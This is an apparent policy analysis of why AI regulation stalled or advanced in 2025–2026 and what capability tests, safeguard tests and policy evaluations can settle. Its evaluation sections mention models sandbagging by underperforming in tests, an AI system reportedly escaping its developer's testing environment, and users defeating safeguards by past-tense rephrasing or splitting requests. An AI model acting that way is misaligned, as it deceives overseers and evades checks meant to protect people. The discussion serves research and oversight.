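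In its November 2025 proposal, the European Commission explained that companies weren't in a position to comply. Standards bodies hadn't finished the technical standards that would tell companies how to meet the law's general requirements, and some member states hadn't appointed the authorities that would enforce it. This is an unusual kind of response uncertainty, because European institutions could end it by finishing their own work. Further research on what AI can do, or on the harm it causes, wouldn't have helped much.

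The Commission had wanted the duties to begin once it confirmed that the standards and other support were ready, or on the later dates if it had not done so by then. Under that plan, the law itself would have let the blocking uncertainty delay the duties. The European Parliament and the member states chose fixed dates instead, so companies can no longer gain time from delays in drafting the standards unless legislators change the law again. Deadlines had the same advantage for workplace rules in the United States.

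Industry pressure may also have contributed. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies asked for a two-year pause. The Commission publicly refused, then proposed its own delay four months later. But it had another reason to change its mind, because the start date was closer and the standards still weren't ready. The EU didn't delay its duties for general-purpose models, where the guidance was late but arrived in time. The code of practice explaining those duties was due in May 2025 and appeared in July, and the duties began in August as scheduled. Of the delays discussed here, the Commission's is the one whose official reason seems most likely to be the real one.

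### What the White House did after Mythos

The US government acted faster after Anthropic restricted the release of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. The model could reportedly find thousands of security flaws in major operating systems without human help. Until then, the Trump administration had focused on removing obstacles to AI. For example, its December 2025 executive order set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

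After the Mythos news, White House economic adviser Kevin Hassett said the administration might require some future models to go through a process so that companies would release them only "after they've been proven safe". This would have put the burden of proof on developers. The order that followed in June, titled "Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security" according to Fortune (2026), was much milder. It set up a voluntary framework for companies to give the government access to models before release. The Commerce Department's testing centre also signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, adding to those it had with Anthropic and OpenAI.

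On 12 June the government went further and used export controls to block non-US citizens from using two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable. Anthropic had to withdraw both models until 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). The article argues that the government now has a licensing system in practice, although the June order says it creates no licensing requirement.

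News of Mythos's capabilities probably sped up these decisions. Within weeks, the president went from opposing AI rules to considering mandatory review, though his general policy hadn't changed, and CSIS also attributes the shift to Mythos. Officials didn't wait to learn how much harm the model would cause, and in June an outside review still found its practical advantage in finding flaws unclear. Uncertainty about capability seems to have mattered more to this decision than uncertainty about impact.

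But the news didn't determine what the government would do. Officials with the same information considered compulsory review, chose a voluntary scheme and then imposed a compulsory restriction on one company. They could do this because the president can issue orders without a vote and the Commerce Department already had power over exports. The Surgeon General had no comparable power over leaded petrol in 1925. The restriction, which lasted 19 days, was also easy to reverse, so officials didn't need to be as sure that it was right.

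Congress had the same news about AI capabilities but has passed no comparable law. This suggests that the news sped up the decision only because someone already had the authority to act on it.

### Congress before and after the September warnings

In early June 2026, before the warnings, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft House bill on frontier models, the Great American AI Act. According to Roll Call (2026), it would have overridden state laws on the development of AI models, but not their use, for three years, and would have turned the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois into federal ones. Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported that groups representing industry, civil society and labour all opposed the draft.

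The sponsors revised the draft and introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July. Nat Purser of AVERI, an AI auditing organisation, had been concerned about the draft. In a statement collected by Capitol Releases, Purser praised the new version for its narrower override of state laws and strong auditing rules. A supporter quoted by Representative Trahan's office pointed to an advanced AI system that had escaped its developer's testing environment that week. The incident was a timely argument for the bill, but can't be why the sponsors wrote the bill.

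By 17 September, 11 AI bills had cleared committee, but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). One would require transparency, incident reports and outside audits, a description that fits the FRONTIER Act.

According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, Democratic senator Amy Klobuchar and Republican senators Ted Cruz and John Thune were negotiating a safety bill by 10 September, largely because Jacob Coxon had resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI could cause human extinction. They considered letting the commerce secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). The talks had stalled before the end of the month. Cruz told Everett and Gold that any committee vote would have to wait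 for the session after the November election.

House Speaker Mike Johnson called the industry's warnings about extinction overstated and said companies could regulate themselves, while President Trump called the issue a "hoax", according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). Neither man said he was unsure, so this isn't really impact uncertainty.

A study that changes an undecided person's vote may barely affect someone who is already confident. Suppose one legislator puts the chance of catastrophe at 10% and another at 0.1%, and both see a test result that is ten times as likely if the danger is real as if it is not. The first should raise her estimate to about 53%, but the second should raise his only to about 1%. Trump's confidence matters more than most people's because he can veto a bill.

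Some members of Congress accepted that there was a problem but disagreed on the remedy. Republican Senator Thom Tillis rejected the word "hoax" but wanted industry to design the rules first and Congress to then make some of them law. Democrat Maria Cantwell wanted strong federal standards and independent testing. Other members disagreed about which department should be in charge. Trahan preferred Commerce, partly so that the public could see its work. A bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would have the Energy Department test advanced models. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran wanted to let Homeland Security order a shutdown.

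Some of this is response uncertainty. Tillis and Cantwell might come closer together if a study showed how often outside tests catch dangerous abilities that developers miss. But none of the senators in charge of the bill named a fact he was waiting for. Cruz asked whether they would get bipartisan agreement, Thune wondered whether the bill would gain any traction, and John Barrasso, the second-ranking Senate Republican, pointed to the lack of time. Gold (2026), in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*, identified the disagreement over how far to go as the main threat to the talks, and that disagreement looks more like bargaining than response uncertainty.

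Cantwell opposed overriding state laws if the federal standard was too weak, so the dispute over state laws was tied to the dispute over the standard's strength. A stronger standard might win her vote but lose a Republican's. Some Democrats and safety advocates disliked even the FRONTIER Act's narrower override. Part of this disagreement is about values rather than uncertainty.

**Committees and time.** PYMNTS noted that several House committees would have to approve their parts of another broad AI package, from Lieu and Obernolte, with little of the 2026 calendar left. More information about AI would not remove that obstacle. But lack of time doesn't fully explain the delay, because the House did pass a bill on the electricity costs of data centres on 16 September, according to the Associated Press. Again, the bill with the best chance was one that required little of anyone. News From The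 States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) called it relatively toothless and the only AI action Congress could plausibly take before the election.

**China.** Johnson argued that a moratorium on AI development would make the United States lose its lead over China. This is a claim about a policy's effects, so doubts about it are response uncertainty. But none of the bipartisan bills described above would impose a moratorium. The argument is stronger against a testing rule that delays every release by months than against a duty to publish a safety framework, and researchers could study how long that delay would be.

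The election may change some of this. Giella (2026) reported in *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan in Chuck Schumer Senate Majority Leader battle* that Democrats won majorities in both chambers. Van Hollen, who is challenging Schumer for the leadership, promised to advance mandatory independent evaluation and create a joint committee on AI. He was answering a letter that Senator John Hickenlooper had sent to both candidates (Senator Hickenlooper's office, 2026). Hickenlooper wrote that the Senate was "acting too slowly," asked for a plan from the first day, and suggested a select committee with enough power and resources to keep up with the technology.

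Neither senator blamed the delay on missing evidence. Like the city officials who wanted their superiors to prioritise a new letter, they thought the problem was leadership and organisation. However, they were writing during a leadership contest, when candidates have little to gain from admitting they don't know what to do. The new majority will also still need Republican support, because most bills need 60 votes to get past a filibuster and Hickenlooper expected Democrats to hold at most 56 seats. Bills that don't pass before the new Congress meets in January will have to start again.

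### The cases side by side

| Case | Kind of uncertainty | Its apparent role | Other likely causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, vetoed | Capability and response | Stated reason, but Newsom later accepted a similar threshold | Heavier duties, industry opposition |
| Colorado's law, first postponed in 2025 | Response | Part of the stated reason | Disputes over liability and intent |
| EU high-risk duties, postponed | Response | Probably a real cause | Industry pressure |
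| Congress, no frontier law | Some impact and response | Minor compared with confident disagreement | State laws, committees, time, party bargaining |
| SB 53 and RAISE, passed | Capability and impact | Didn't stop disclosure duties | Low cost, weaker opposition |
| SB 315, passed | Capability and impact | Didn't stop audits | Later start for audits, possibly the Mythos news |
| White House action after Mythos | Capability | Less of it probably sped up action | Existing legal powers, easy reversal |

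Response uncertainty appears in every case of delay, but it looks like the main cause only in the EU. Impact uncertainty is rarer than the public argument about AI might suggest, partly because the politicians who disputed the danger sounded certain.

These few prominent cases are not a random sample. They leave out governments that never got as far as a bill, where uncertainty may have done more to prevent action. The reasons are also the ones politicians gave in public. A governor who vetoes a bill to keep companies in his state has a strong incentive to talk about its thresholds instead, and a senator who is confused may prefer to blame the legislative schedule. Some of the classifications are debatable. If Colorado's dispute was mainly about who should be liable, it belongs under value disagreement, and response uncertainty explains even less of the delay.

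## What tests of AI systems can settle

When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he asked for an analysis of where AI capabilities were heading. After the Mythos news, the White House arranged to examine new models before release. Tests can supply some of the facts both wanted, but they reveal more when they closely resemble real use.

| Type of test | What researchers do | What it helps to settle | What stays open |
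|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | Score a model on a fixed set of tasks | Capability on those tasks | Other capabilities, impact |
| Expert-run test | Have specialists probe a model and adapt as they go | Capability against a determined tester | Whatever the testers missed, impact |
| Uplift study | Compare people who have AI with people who don't | Whether people can make use of a capability | Whether they would try, and what other people could do |
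| Field trial | Study AI in something like ordinary use | Impact on those people over that period | Other settings, rare disasters |
| Incident data | Collect reports of harm after release | Impact so far | Causes, unreported harm, future harm |
| Safeguard test | Try to get past a protection | Response: whether the protection holds | Whether it prevents harm overall |

### Benchmarks and expert testers

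Benchmarks are easy to repeat, so researchers can use them to compare models and follow progress. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in the experts' own specialties, according to METR (2026), a research group that tests AI models. The result removed much of the doubt about whether AI had expert knowledge of virology, but nobody knew whether a beginner could use that knowledge to make an experiment work.

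Newer benchmarks are closer to real work. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduces 100 routine tasks that use raw experimental data. OpenAI says existing benchmarks rely on images chosen for scientific papers and may miss how ambiguous real results are. But a model may still be able to do dangerous things that even a more realistic benchmark doesn't test.

Expert testers can follow up on promising leads. In red-teaming, for example, they act as attackers and search for weaknesses. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models' hacking ability partly with "capture the flag" challenges, where a model must break into a system and retrieve hidden text. It also builds simulated networks that take many steps to take over. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports continued improvement on the challenges and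 significant improvement on the simulated attacks.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) adds that Mythos Preview completed one of the institute's simulated attacks in 3 of 10 attempts, while every other model failed all 10. But the institute couldn't determine whether Mythos could attack well-defended systems, as the journalist Tom Quinn reported.

Epoch AI also combined about 15 hacking benchmarks into a single index. Mythos Preview scored about seven months ahead of the index's trend since early 2025, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months. Most of these benchmarks test whether a model can turn a software flaw into a working attack, so the jump in that ability was real. The damage it leads to also depends on who gets access to the model and how quickly companies repair their software, and no benchmark measures either.

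### Uplift studies with novices in biology

An uplift study tests whether people can do more with a model's help. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran the largest public trial of this kind in a biology laboratory, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and gave them eight weeks in a fully equipped lab. Everyone could use the internet, and a randomly chosen half could also use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous answers.

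The participants had to complete five tasks that resemble the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence, and they got goals but no instructions. Only 4 of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%).

AI may have helped with parts of the work. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the others, though chance alone would produce a gap this large about 6% of the time. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.4, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. The trial therefore makes a very large effect unlikely for those models and users, but its results are consistent with anything from a slight hindrance to a doubling.

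AI helped novices much more with computer tasks than in the laboratory trial. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested 57 people on eight sets of written and programming tasks. AI made them 4.16 times as accurate, according to a comparison of uplift studies in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026). Both studies used models of about the same age, so newer technology doesn't explain the difference.

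*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) warns against directly comparing estimates from such different kinds of study, and a fourfold gain in correct answers isn't the same as a fourfold gain in working experiments. But the contrast suggests that a legislator who saw only the computer-based result would overestimate how much these models helped beginners in a lab.

Lab work takes manual skill, which a chatbot can't teach, but Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, found that this only partly explains why LLMs didn't help novices in the lab. They re-examined the AI group's notebooks and conversations for one task, which involved choosing the right pieces of DNA and then joining them. The original analysis counted 56 people as having requested the right pieces, and only 12 of them succeeded, which made lab skill look like the main obstacle.

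But many of the 56 had requested several pieces and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 people used the right pieces and the right method in their last attempt. If 12 of those 29 succeeded, the success rate for the manual step was about 41%, rather than the 21% for all 56. The models had often given wrong advice, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of those mistakes. A new trial might find more uplift, but nobody knows how many of the people who chose the wrong pieces or method would have succeeded at the manual step.

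The latest controlled trial with novices is much smaller. In *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a developer compared its new model, Beam, with an existing one, Kimi K3. Twenty people had five hours to plan, using only their assigned model, how to reconstruct a dangerous virus. Eight of the ten people with Kimi K3 and nine of the ten with Beam scored zero.

The report concludes that neither model gives novices material help. The data don't fully support this, because the trial had no group without AI. Also, if one person in ten scores above zero, the true share might still be as high as 39%, at 95% confidence. The design makes more sense as a test of marginal risk, because people can already use Kimi K3. But with ten people per model, it could have detected only a very large difference between the models.

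A trial with novices also reveals little about other users. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that organised groups can pool their skills to get more out of the same information, while insiders can get around checks that would stop an outsider. States may gain less in relative terms because they already have experts, but a small improvement could matter more when a state makes it. No uplift study can show how many people would try to build a weapon, which is a large part of the impact uncertainty.

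Researchers can check in advance whether a trial is likely to change anyone's mind. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 30 people with strong forecasting records, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict the results of the laboratory trial. They then asked the participants how the actual results had affected their views of the danger. Before paying for a trial, a government could ask its advisers what results they expect and whether any plausible result would change their advice.

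### Persuasion in experiments and in ordinary use

Research on persuasion shows most clearly that a strong capability can have a small impact. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with skilled humans at changing people's opinions on British political issues. The humans included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues and spent about eight paid hours preparing. On a 100-point scale, the debaters moved opinion 8.3 points more than a neutral chat did. AI moved it 4.6 points further than the debaters did and 5.9 points further than professional canvassers did.

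In another experiment, people could donate any part of a £1 bonus to charity. Canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence, and AI raised it by 21.3 pence. AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it can deliver. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human-length messages sent at human speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it.

These results settle much of the capability question for text conversations. But the participants had agreed to a conversation, which typically lasted 14 minutes. Outside an experiment, a chatbot's owner who wants to change people's politics first has to get them talking about politics.

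In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested what happens when people use a chatbot for their own purposes. They built a chatbot and paid 3,160 registered voters to use it regularly. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot secretly argued against each person's view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted the conversation. Another group used a normal chatbot for the same period, then had one conversation in which it openly argued against their view.

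| | Eight weeks of covert persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Change in attitude, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Change in support for a $1,500 monthly payment | 1 point | 21 points |

The covert effect on support for the payment could plausibly be from −1.6 to 3.7 points. Four in ten people in the covert group never encountered the subject, even though the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to give it more chances to come up.

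The rarity of the covert arguments explains only part of the gap. Being in the covert group raised a person's chance of hearing the chatbot's argument by 51 percentage points. If the whole effect came through those conversations, it was about 0.068 standard deviations for each person they reached. Exposure therefore accounts for a factor of about two, and the covert arguments were still about five times weaker than an open conversation. One likely reason is that they were shorter, typically with 54 words about basic income per conversation, compared with 212 in the open one.

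Timing may also have favoured the open conversation, because the researchers measured its effect right away. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again after five to ten months, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. If the effect of the open conversation shrank by the same proportion, it would be about 0.05 standard deviations, not far above the covert effect. A regulator who wants to know how AI will affect an election therefore needs to know both how persuasive it is and how soon before the vote people talk to it.

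The field trial leaves some impact uncertainty. Velez and colleagues chose an issue on which opinions should be easy to change, so covert persuasion might have less effect on abortion or immigration. But they also deliberately restrained their chatbot, and a company could train a model specifically to persuade. The company would risk detection, since even the restrained chatbot seemed slightly more biased to users and made them less willing to keep using it. Velez and colleagues recommend that future tests measure how often persuasive content reaches people, which laboratory experiments don't measure.

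### What incident data add

Once a model is in use, researchers can look at what has happened. This is the most direct evidence of its impact, but it is often hard to tell what caused a change.

Companies that used Mythos Preview to check their software got access through an Anthropic programme. In its review of Mythos, Epoch AI counted the serious flaws recorded by 21 organisations and found that the total exceeded the 2025 baseline by 142% in April 2026 and by 262% in May. These increases do not by themselves show that Mythos was far better at finding flaws than earlier models.

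But Anthropic's programme also came with up to $100 million in credits for using its models, so companies were searching much harder. Some earlier models could recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic had presented as examples. Mythos found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms in curl, a widely used piece of software that other AI tools had already checked. Epoch AI concluded that Mythos was clearly better at exploiting flaws, but that its advantage in finding them on a fixed budget was unclear. To separate the effect of the model from that of the extra money, researchers would have to have an older model search the same software on the same budget.

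The rise in recorded flaws is also an ambiguous measure of harm. Defenders found these flaws, and attackers can no longer use the ones that defenders repair. A count of successful attacks would be more informative, but victims often have reasons not to report them.

The reporting rules in the new state laws should help, but a rise in reported incidents may not mean that AI has become more dangerous. If companies report 10% of incidents before a law and 30% after it, reports will triple even if the number of incidents stays the same. Bengio and colleagues note in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that a lack of incident reporting makes it hard to tell how well current safety practices work, so even imperfect reports would be useful.

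Incident data are least useful for the worst dangers. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) point out that people might be unable to detect the most severe cases of an AI system escaping control, trace their cause or recover from them. A government that waits for such an incident to resolve its impact uncertainty may learn the answer too late to act on it.

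### Why capability tests leave doubt

Tests of capability are the most developed kind, but even they don't fully settle what a model can do, partly because the score depends on how hard the testers try, including how many attempts they allow. A model that solves a hacking challenge in one attempt out of ten has a 72% chance of solving it at least once in 12 attempts. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI scores some of its hacking tests on 12 attempts, while AISI reports the average for single attempts. The same model could therefore look weak in one set of results and strong in the other. The single-attempt score is more relevant if an attacker would get caught after one failure, and the 12-attempt score is more relevant if the attacker can keep trying.

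Test results also depend on the tools and the model version used. Bengio and colleagues report that red-teaming results vary with who the testers are, how many rounds they run and which tools the model can use. Some people thought Mythos Preview was no better than OpenAI's GPT-5.5 because they had seen results for an early version of Mythos. The version Anthropic gave to companies in April was much stronger.

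A benchmark may also fail to measure the ability it is named for. Models can sometimes answer multiple-choice questions correctly by using a shortcut. Scores can understate ability too. One hacking benchmark in Epoch AI's index tests whether models can exploit 898 real flaws, but its creators estimate that only 60–70% of these flaws allow the required kind of attack. A score of 60% may therefore look mediocre when it is close to the highest possible. Once several models are near that maximum, the benchmark can't distinguish them, which is another reason people underrated Mythos.

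Bengio and colleagues call the difference between how AI systems perform in tests and in real use the "evaluation gap". In one study they describe, developers trained language models to sound warm or empathetic. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories, but their benchmark scores hardly changed.

Models are getting better at recognising tests, which adds to the doubt. In some experiments that Bengio and colleagues cite, models have underperformed during evaluations, a behaviour known as sandbagging.

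Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 20% chance that a model is dangerous, and has a test that detects 90% of dangerous models and never raises a false alarm. If the model passes, the regulator should lower the probability to about 2%. But if half of the dangerous models that the test would otherwise detect can recognise the test and hide their ability, a pass should lower the probability only to about 12%. A failure would still show that the model is dangerous.

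Researchers disagree about how well models understand their own situation. Uuk and colleagues reviewed 19 studies of abilities and tendencies that could lead to a loss of control. The evidence leaned slightly against models being aware that they are AIs in a particular situation. But the models tested were released no later than mid-2025, and the tests couldn't separate real self-knowledge from memorised facts, so the results shouldn't reassure anyone about the models of late 2026.

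The same review assessed whether each study measured what it claimed to, covered the whole ability, and applied outside the laboratory. None of the 19 studies got a high rating on the last point. Many of the tests used artificial scenarios, which better funding can partly fix. But a responsible test can only be so realistic, because nobody should release a model onto the internet to find out whether it can copy itself from one company's computers to another's. For such abilities, regulators may have to decide on weaker evidence than they would accept for other dangers. Uuk and colleagues argue that weak evidence of a possible catastrophe is a reason to gather more evidence, not to dismiss the danger or panic.

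Test results go out of date quickly. Hong and colleagues tested models from mid-2025 and published in February 2026, and by November newer models had stopped making some of the mistakes that held their participants back. AISI has had to keep building harder hacking tests since 2023. Rerunning a benchmark on a new model takes little time, but a laboratory trial with 153 people takes months. A government that wants uplift evidence about the next generation of models should have the laboratory, participants and test plan ready before those models arrive.

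### Testing the safeguards

Most model evaluations address uncertainty about capability, but tests of safeguards address part of the uncertainty about the response. For example, the effect of a law requiring developers to block requests for help with weapons depends on whether the blocking works.

In the simplest test, testers send a model dangerous requests and count how many it refuses. *BioTIER* (2026) is a benchmark of this kind for biology. The testers also need to send harmless requests, because otherwise a model that refuses everything would get a perfect score. Suppose one biology request in 10,000 is malicious, and a filter blocks 95% of malicious requests and 1% of harmless ones. It would block about 105 harmless requests for every malicious one it blocked. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much the users who sent the harmless requests lose, which is one of the rule's downsides.

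A high refusal rate can also mislead because attackers adapt. If a safeguard stops 99% of attempts and each attempt is independent, someone who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of getting through at least once. Bengio and colleagues report that users can sometimes defeat safeguards by putting a request in the past tense or splitting it into smaller steps. Such attacks succeed less often than before, but still fairly often. A useful safeguard test therefore has to include people who try new approaches after each refusal, and it should also check whether the company can notice and ban them.

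Developers often combine safeguards, such as training a model to refuse harmful requests and adding filters for requests and answers. If three layers each stop 90% of attacks and fail independently, only one attack in 1,000 gets past all of them. But if the attacks that get past one layer also get past the others, one in ten does. Testers can't distinguish these cases by testing each layer separately, so they also need to attack the whole system.

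A safeguard that works on one model may not work on the next. *Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift* (2026) examines how safeguards affect harmful and useful help with biology. The project fixed the rules for each later stage before collecting the data, to avoid adjusting the standard to fit the results. In new set-ups, only two of six checks passed. On 104 new pairs of requests, each with one harmless and one dangerous version, the safeguards met only part of the standard. A law that requires developers to test a safeguard only when they first introduce it would miss such failures.

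The most informative test would measure uplift with safeguards in place. Hong and colleagues measured how much the models could help novices with the filters turned off. A second trial with the filters on would show how much of that help they remove and how much they interfere with legitimate work. Even then, someone blocked by the filters might switch to a model without them. A safeguard test can therefore show whether a required protection holds, but it takes a study of the policy itself to show whether the requirement reduces harm.

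### When a test raises new questions

One objection to testing is that it can leave people less certain. A legislator may feel sure that AI can't help with hacking until a test shows that it might. She then has to think about how attackers would use it, how quickly companies can fix their software and which rule would help. If uncertainty delays decisions, more tests could delay them further.

A test can improve a decision even if it increases uncertainty. Suppose a legislator thinks there is a 5% chance that a model has a dangerous capability. A policy costs 12 and would avert a loss of 80 if the capability exists. It would avert only 4 on average, so she would vote no. Then a test gives a positive result. The test is right 95% of the time, whether or not the capability exists, so the probability rises to 50%. She is now less certain whether the capability exists, but the policy would avert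 40 on average, so she would vote yes.

The positive result has taken her from near certainty to having no idea which answer is right. But the policy now averts 40 on average, so she should vote yes, for an expected gain of 28. Before she ran the test, it had a 9.5% chance of coming back positive, so it was worth about 2.7. A negative result would have lowered the probability to about 0.3%, and she could have voted no with more confidence than before.

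If she had never considered the capability, her earlier confidence was also partly unfounded. The danger existed before the test revealed it, and without the test she would have learned about it from an attack.

But this reply assumes she acts on the new probability. If she insists on being nearly certain before she votes for anything, a positive result gives her a reason to wait for another study. She can avoid this by making an if-then commitment before the test.

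After a positive benchmark result, a policymaker would probably learn little from a second benchmark about how much harm to expect. She would learn more from an uplift study or a limited field trial. If she already thinks the danger justifies acting, her remaining doubts are probably about the policy.

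## What studies of policies can settle

Policy evaluation tries to establish whether companies obey a policy, whether they behave differently because of it, whether it reduces harm, and what it costs. Each question is usually harder to answer than the one before. An inspector can often check compliance from records. To show that a rule changed behaviour, a researcher also has to estimate what companies would have done without it. To show that it reduced harm, she has to measure the harm too, and victims may not know about it. Costs are hard to measure because they include the loss of products that companies decided not to launch.

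Most AI rules are too new for anyone to have answered even the easier questions. New York City's law on automated hiring tools is one of the few that outsiders have studied closely.

### New York City's hiring law

The law covers software that helps employers decide whom to hire or promote. *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, a page by the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, explains that employers can't use such a tool unless it has had a bias audit within the past year. They must also publish information about the audit and notify candidates. Enforcement began on 5 July 2023.

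The auditor's main task is to calculate impact ratios. If a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the impact ratio for women is 40% divided by 50%, or 0.8. Federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of a possible problem, but the city's law sets no minimum. An employer that publishes a ratio of 0.3 has obeyed that law, though other laws against discrimination still apply.

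In late 2023, 155 students at Cornell University searched for audits and notices from 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each. They found 18 audits and 13 notices, according to *Null Compliance* (2024). Among the 267 employers with openings in New York City, 14 had posted an audit (5%) and 12 a notice (4%).

The 95% of employers that posted no audit did not necessarily break the law. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than anything else, or lets it overrule other conclusions, including human ones. Two employers can therefore use the same software and only one of them needs an audit. Outsiders can't tell which employers are covered, and of the 26 that answered follow-up questions, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. The study therefore can't establish how many of the 267 employers used a covered tool. If 40% did,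 only about 13% of those had posted an audit, but if 6% did, nearly all of them had.

The State Comptroller, who audits public bodies in New York, later examined how well the city had enforced the law up to June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the results. The department had reviewed 32 companies' posted audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The staff also made test calls about hiring tools to the city's hotline, and 75% never reached the department. If real callers fared no better, the department received only about one in four of the complaints people tried to make, so a low number of complaints is weak evidence that employers obeyed the law.

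The Comptroller's review shows that many posted audits may fall short of the rules and that the city's records understate this. But the review can't show how many employers should have posted an audit and didn't.

Stricter enforcement could help answer that. By November 2026 the department had a new commissioner, more money and staff, and a new research and analytics division, according to WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026). If many employers now publish audits of tools they were already using, a lot of them probably should have done so earlier, though some may be publishing audits the law doesn't require out of caution.

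### What the posted audits leave unknown

Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the audits the students found were below 0.8, but employers chose which audits to publish. Auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many, if not most, tools on the market fall below 0.8, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then kept it private. Keeping an audit private can make sense for an employer because a published ratio below 0.8 could help someone win a discrimination case, which would be much more expensive than the maximum fine that *Null Compliance* puts at $547,500 a year.

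Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, collected all 116 audits they could find up to early November 2024. In 53% of them, at least one ratio was below 0.8, though each audit contains many ratios and most could be higher. But 83% of the audits lacked the race or sex of some applicants, which can change the ratios substantially. Suppose a tool selects half of the men and 45 of the 100 applicants known to be women, for an impact ratio of 0.9. Another 50 applicants didn't give their sex. If all 50 were women, the true ratio would be 0.6 if the tool rejected them all and about 1.27 if it selected them all.

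Gerchick and colleagues did this calculation for the audits that disclosed how many applicants had missing data. In the worst case, 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8, compared with 28% if the applicants with missing data had the same mix of race and sex as the others.

Auditors can also combine data from different jobs and even different employers. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) points out that the city's guidance doesn't address the difference between a combined ratio and the ratio for a single position. The invented numbers below show why it should.

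| | Men selected | Women selected | Impact ratio for women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job A | 32 of 40 (80%) | 36 of 60 (60%) | 0.75 |
| Job B | 12 of 60 (20%) | 6 of 40 (15%) | 0.75 |
| Both jobs | 44 of 100 (44%) | 42 of 100 (42%) | 0.95 |

The tool puts women at a disadvantage for both jobs, but the combined ratio looks fine because more women apply for the job that is easier to get.

Even perfect audits wouldn't show whether the law reduced discrimination, because nobody has reliable figures on how many employers used these tools before the law, or how the tools treated applicants. But there is some evidence on whether the law worked as intended, with job seekers reading the audits and avoiding employers with biased tools, which would push employers towards fairer ones. The students often couldn't find an audit in half an hour, and none of the published audits explained enough to help someone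 decide whether to apply. The law is therefore unlikely to have achieved much through job seekers' choices, though some employers may have switched tools after seeing their own results.

One employer told the researchers that it complied by not using such tools for jobs in New York City, though it used them elsewhere. This change in behaviour reduces discrimination only if the people who now screen applicants are less biased than the software, and no law requires employers to disclose how biased those people are.

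### Comparing places and dates

To measure the law's effect on discrimination, researchers could compare New York City with a city that has no such law. They could send employers applications that differ only in the applicant's name, so they wouldn't have to rely on what employers publish. Suppose white applicants' lead over Black applicants in interview invitations fell from 10 percentage points to 6 in New York, and from 10 to 8 in Chicago over the same period. The law's estimated effect would be a 2-point reduction rather than 4, assuming the two cities would otherwise have changed by the same amount.

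Illinois introduced its own rules on AI in hiring in January 2026 (Cunningham and Witt, 2026), so Chicago is a good comparison for New York only until then. Researchers could afterwards compare Chicago with places that still have no rule, but this would test a different policy from New York's audits, because Illinois requires employers to give notice and prohibits discriminatory uses of AI.

Comparisons between places can also miss a policy's success. Most employers rent their hiring tools from vendors, who may sell the same tool across the country. If New York's law led a vendor to fix its tool everywhere, discrimination would fall in both cities and the comparison would show no effect.

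Researchers have estimated the effects of other hiring rules. *Testing Common Causality of Covariates* (2026) examines "ban-the-box" policies, which stop employers from asking about criminal records on the first application form. Among private-sector employees, the policies led to jobs that need more preparation, such as training or experience. But the study found no significant effect on the chance of having such a job when it also counted people without work. An evaluation of only employed people would have made the policies seem more successful.

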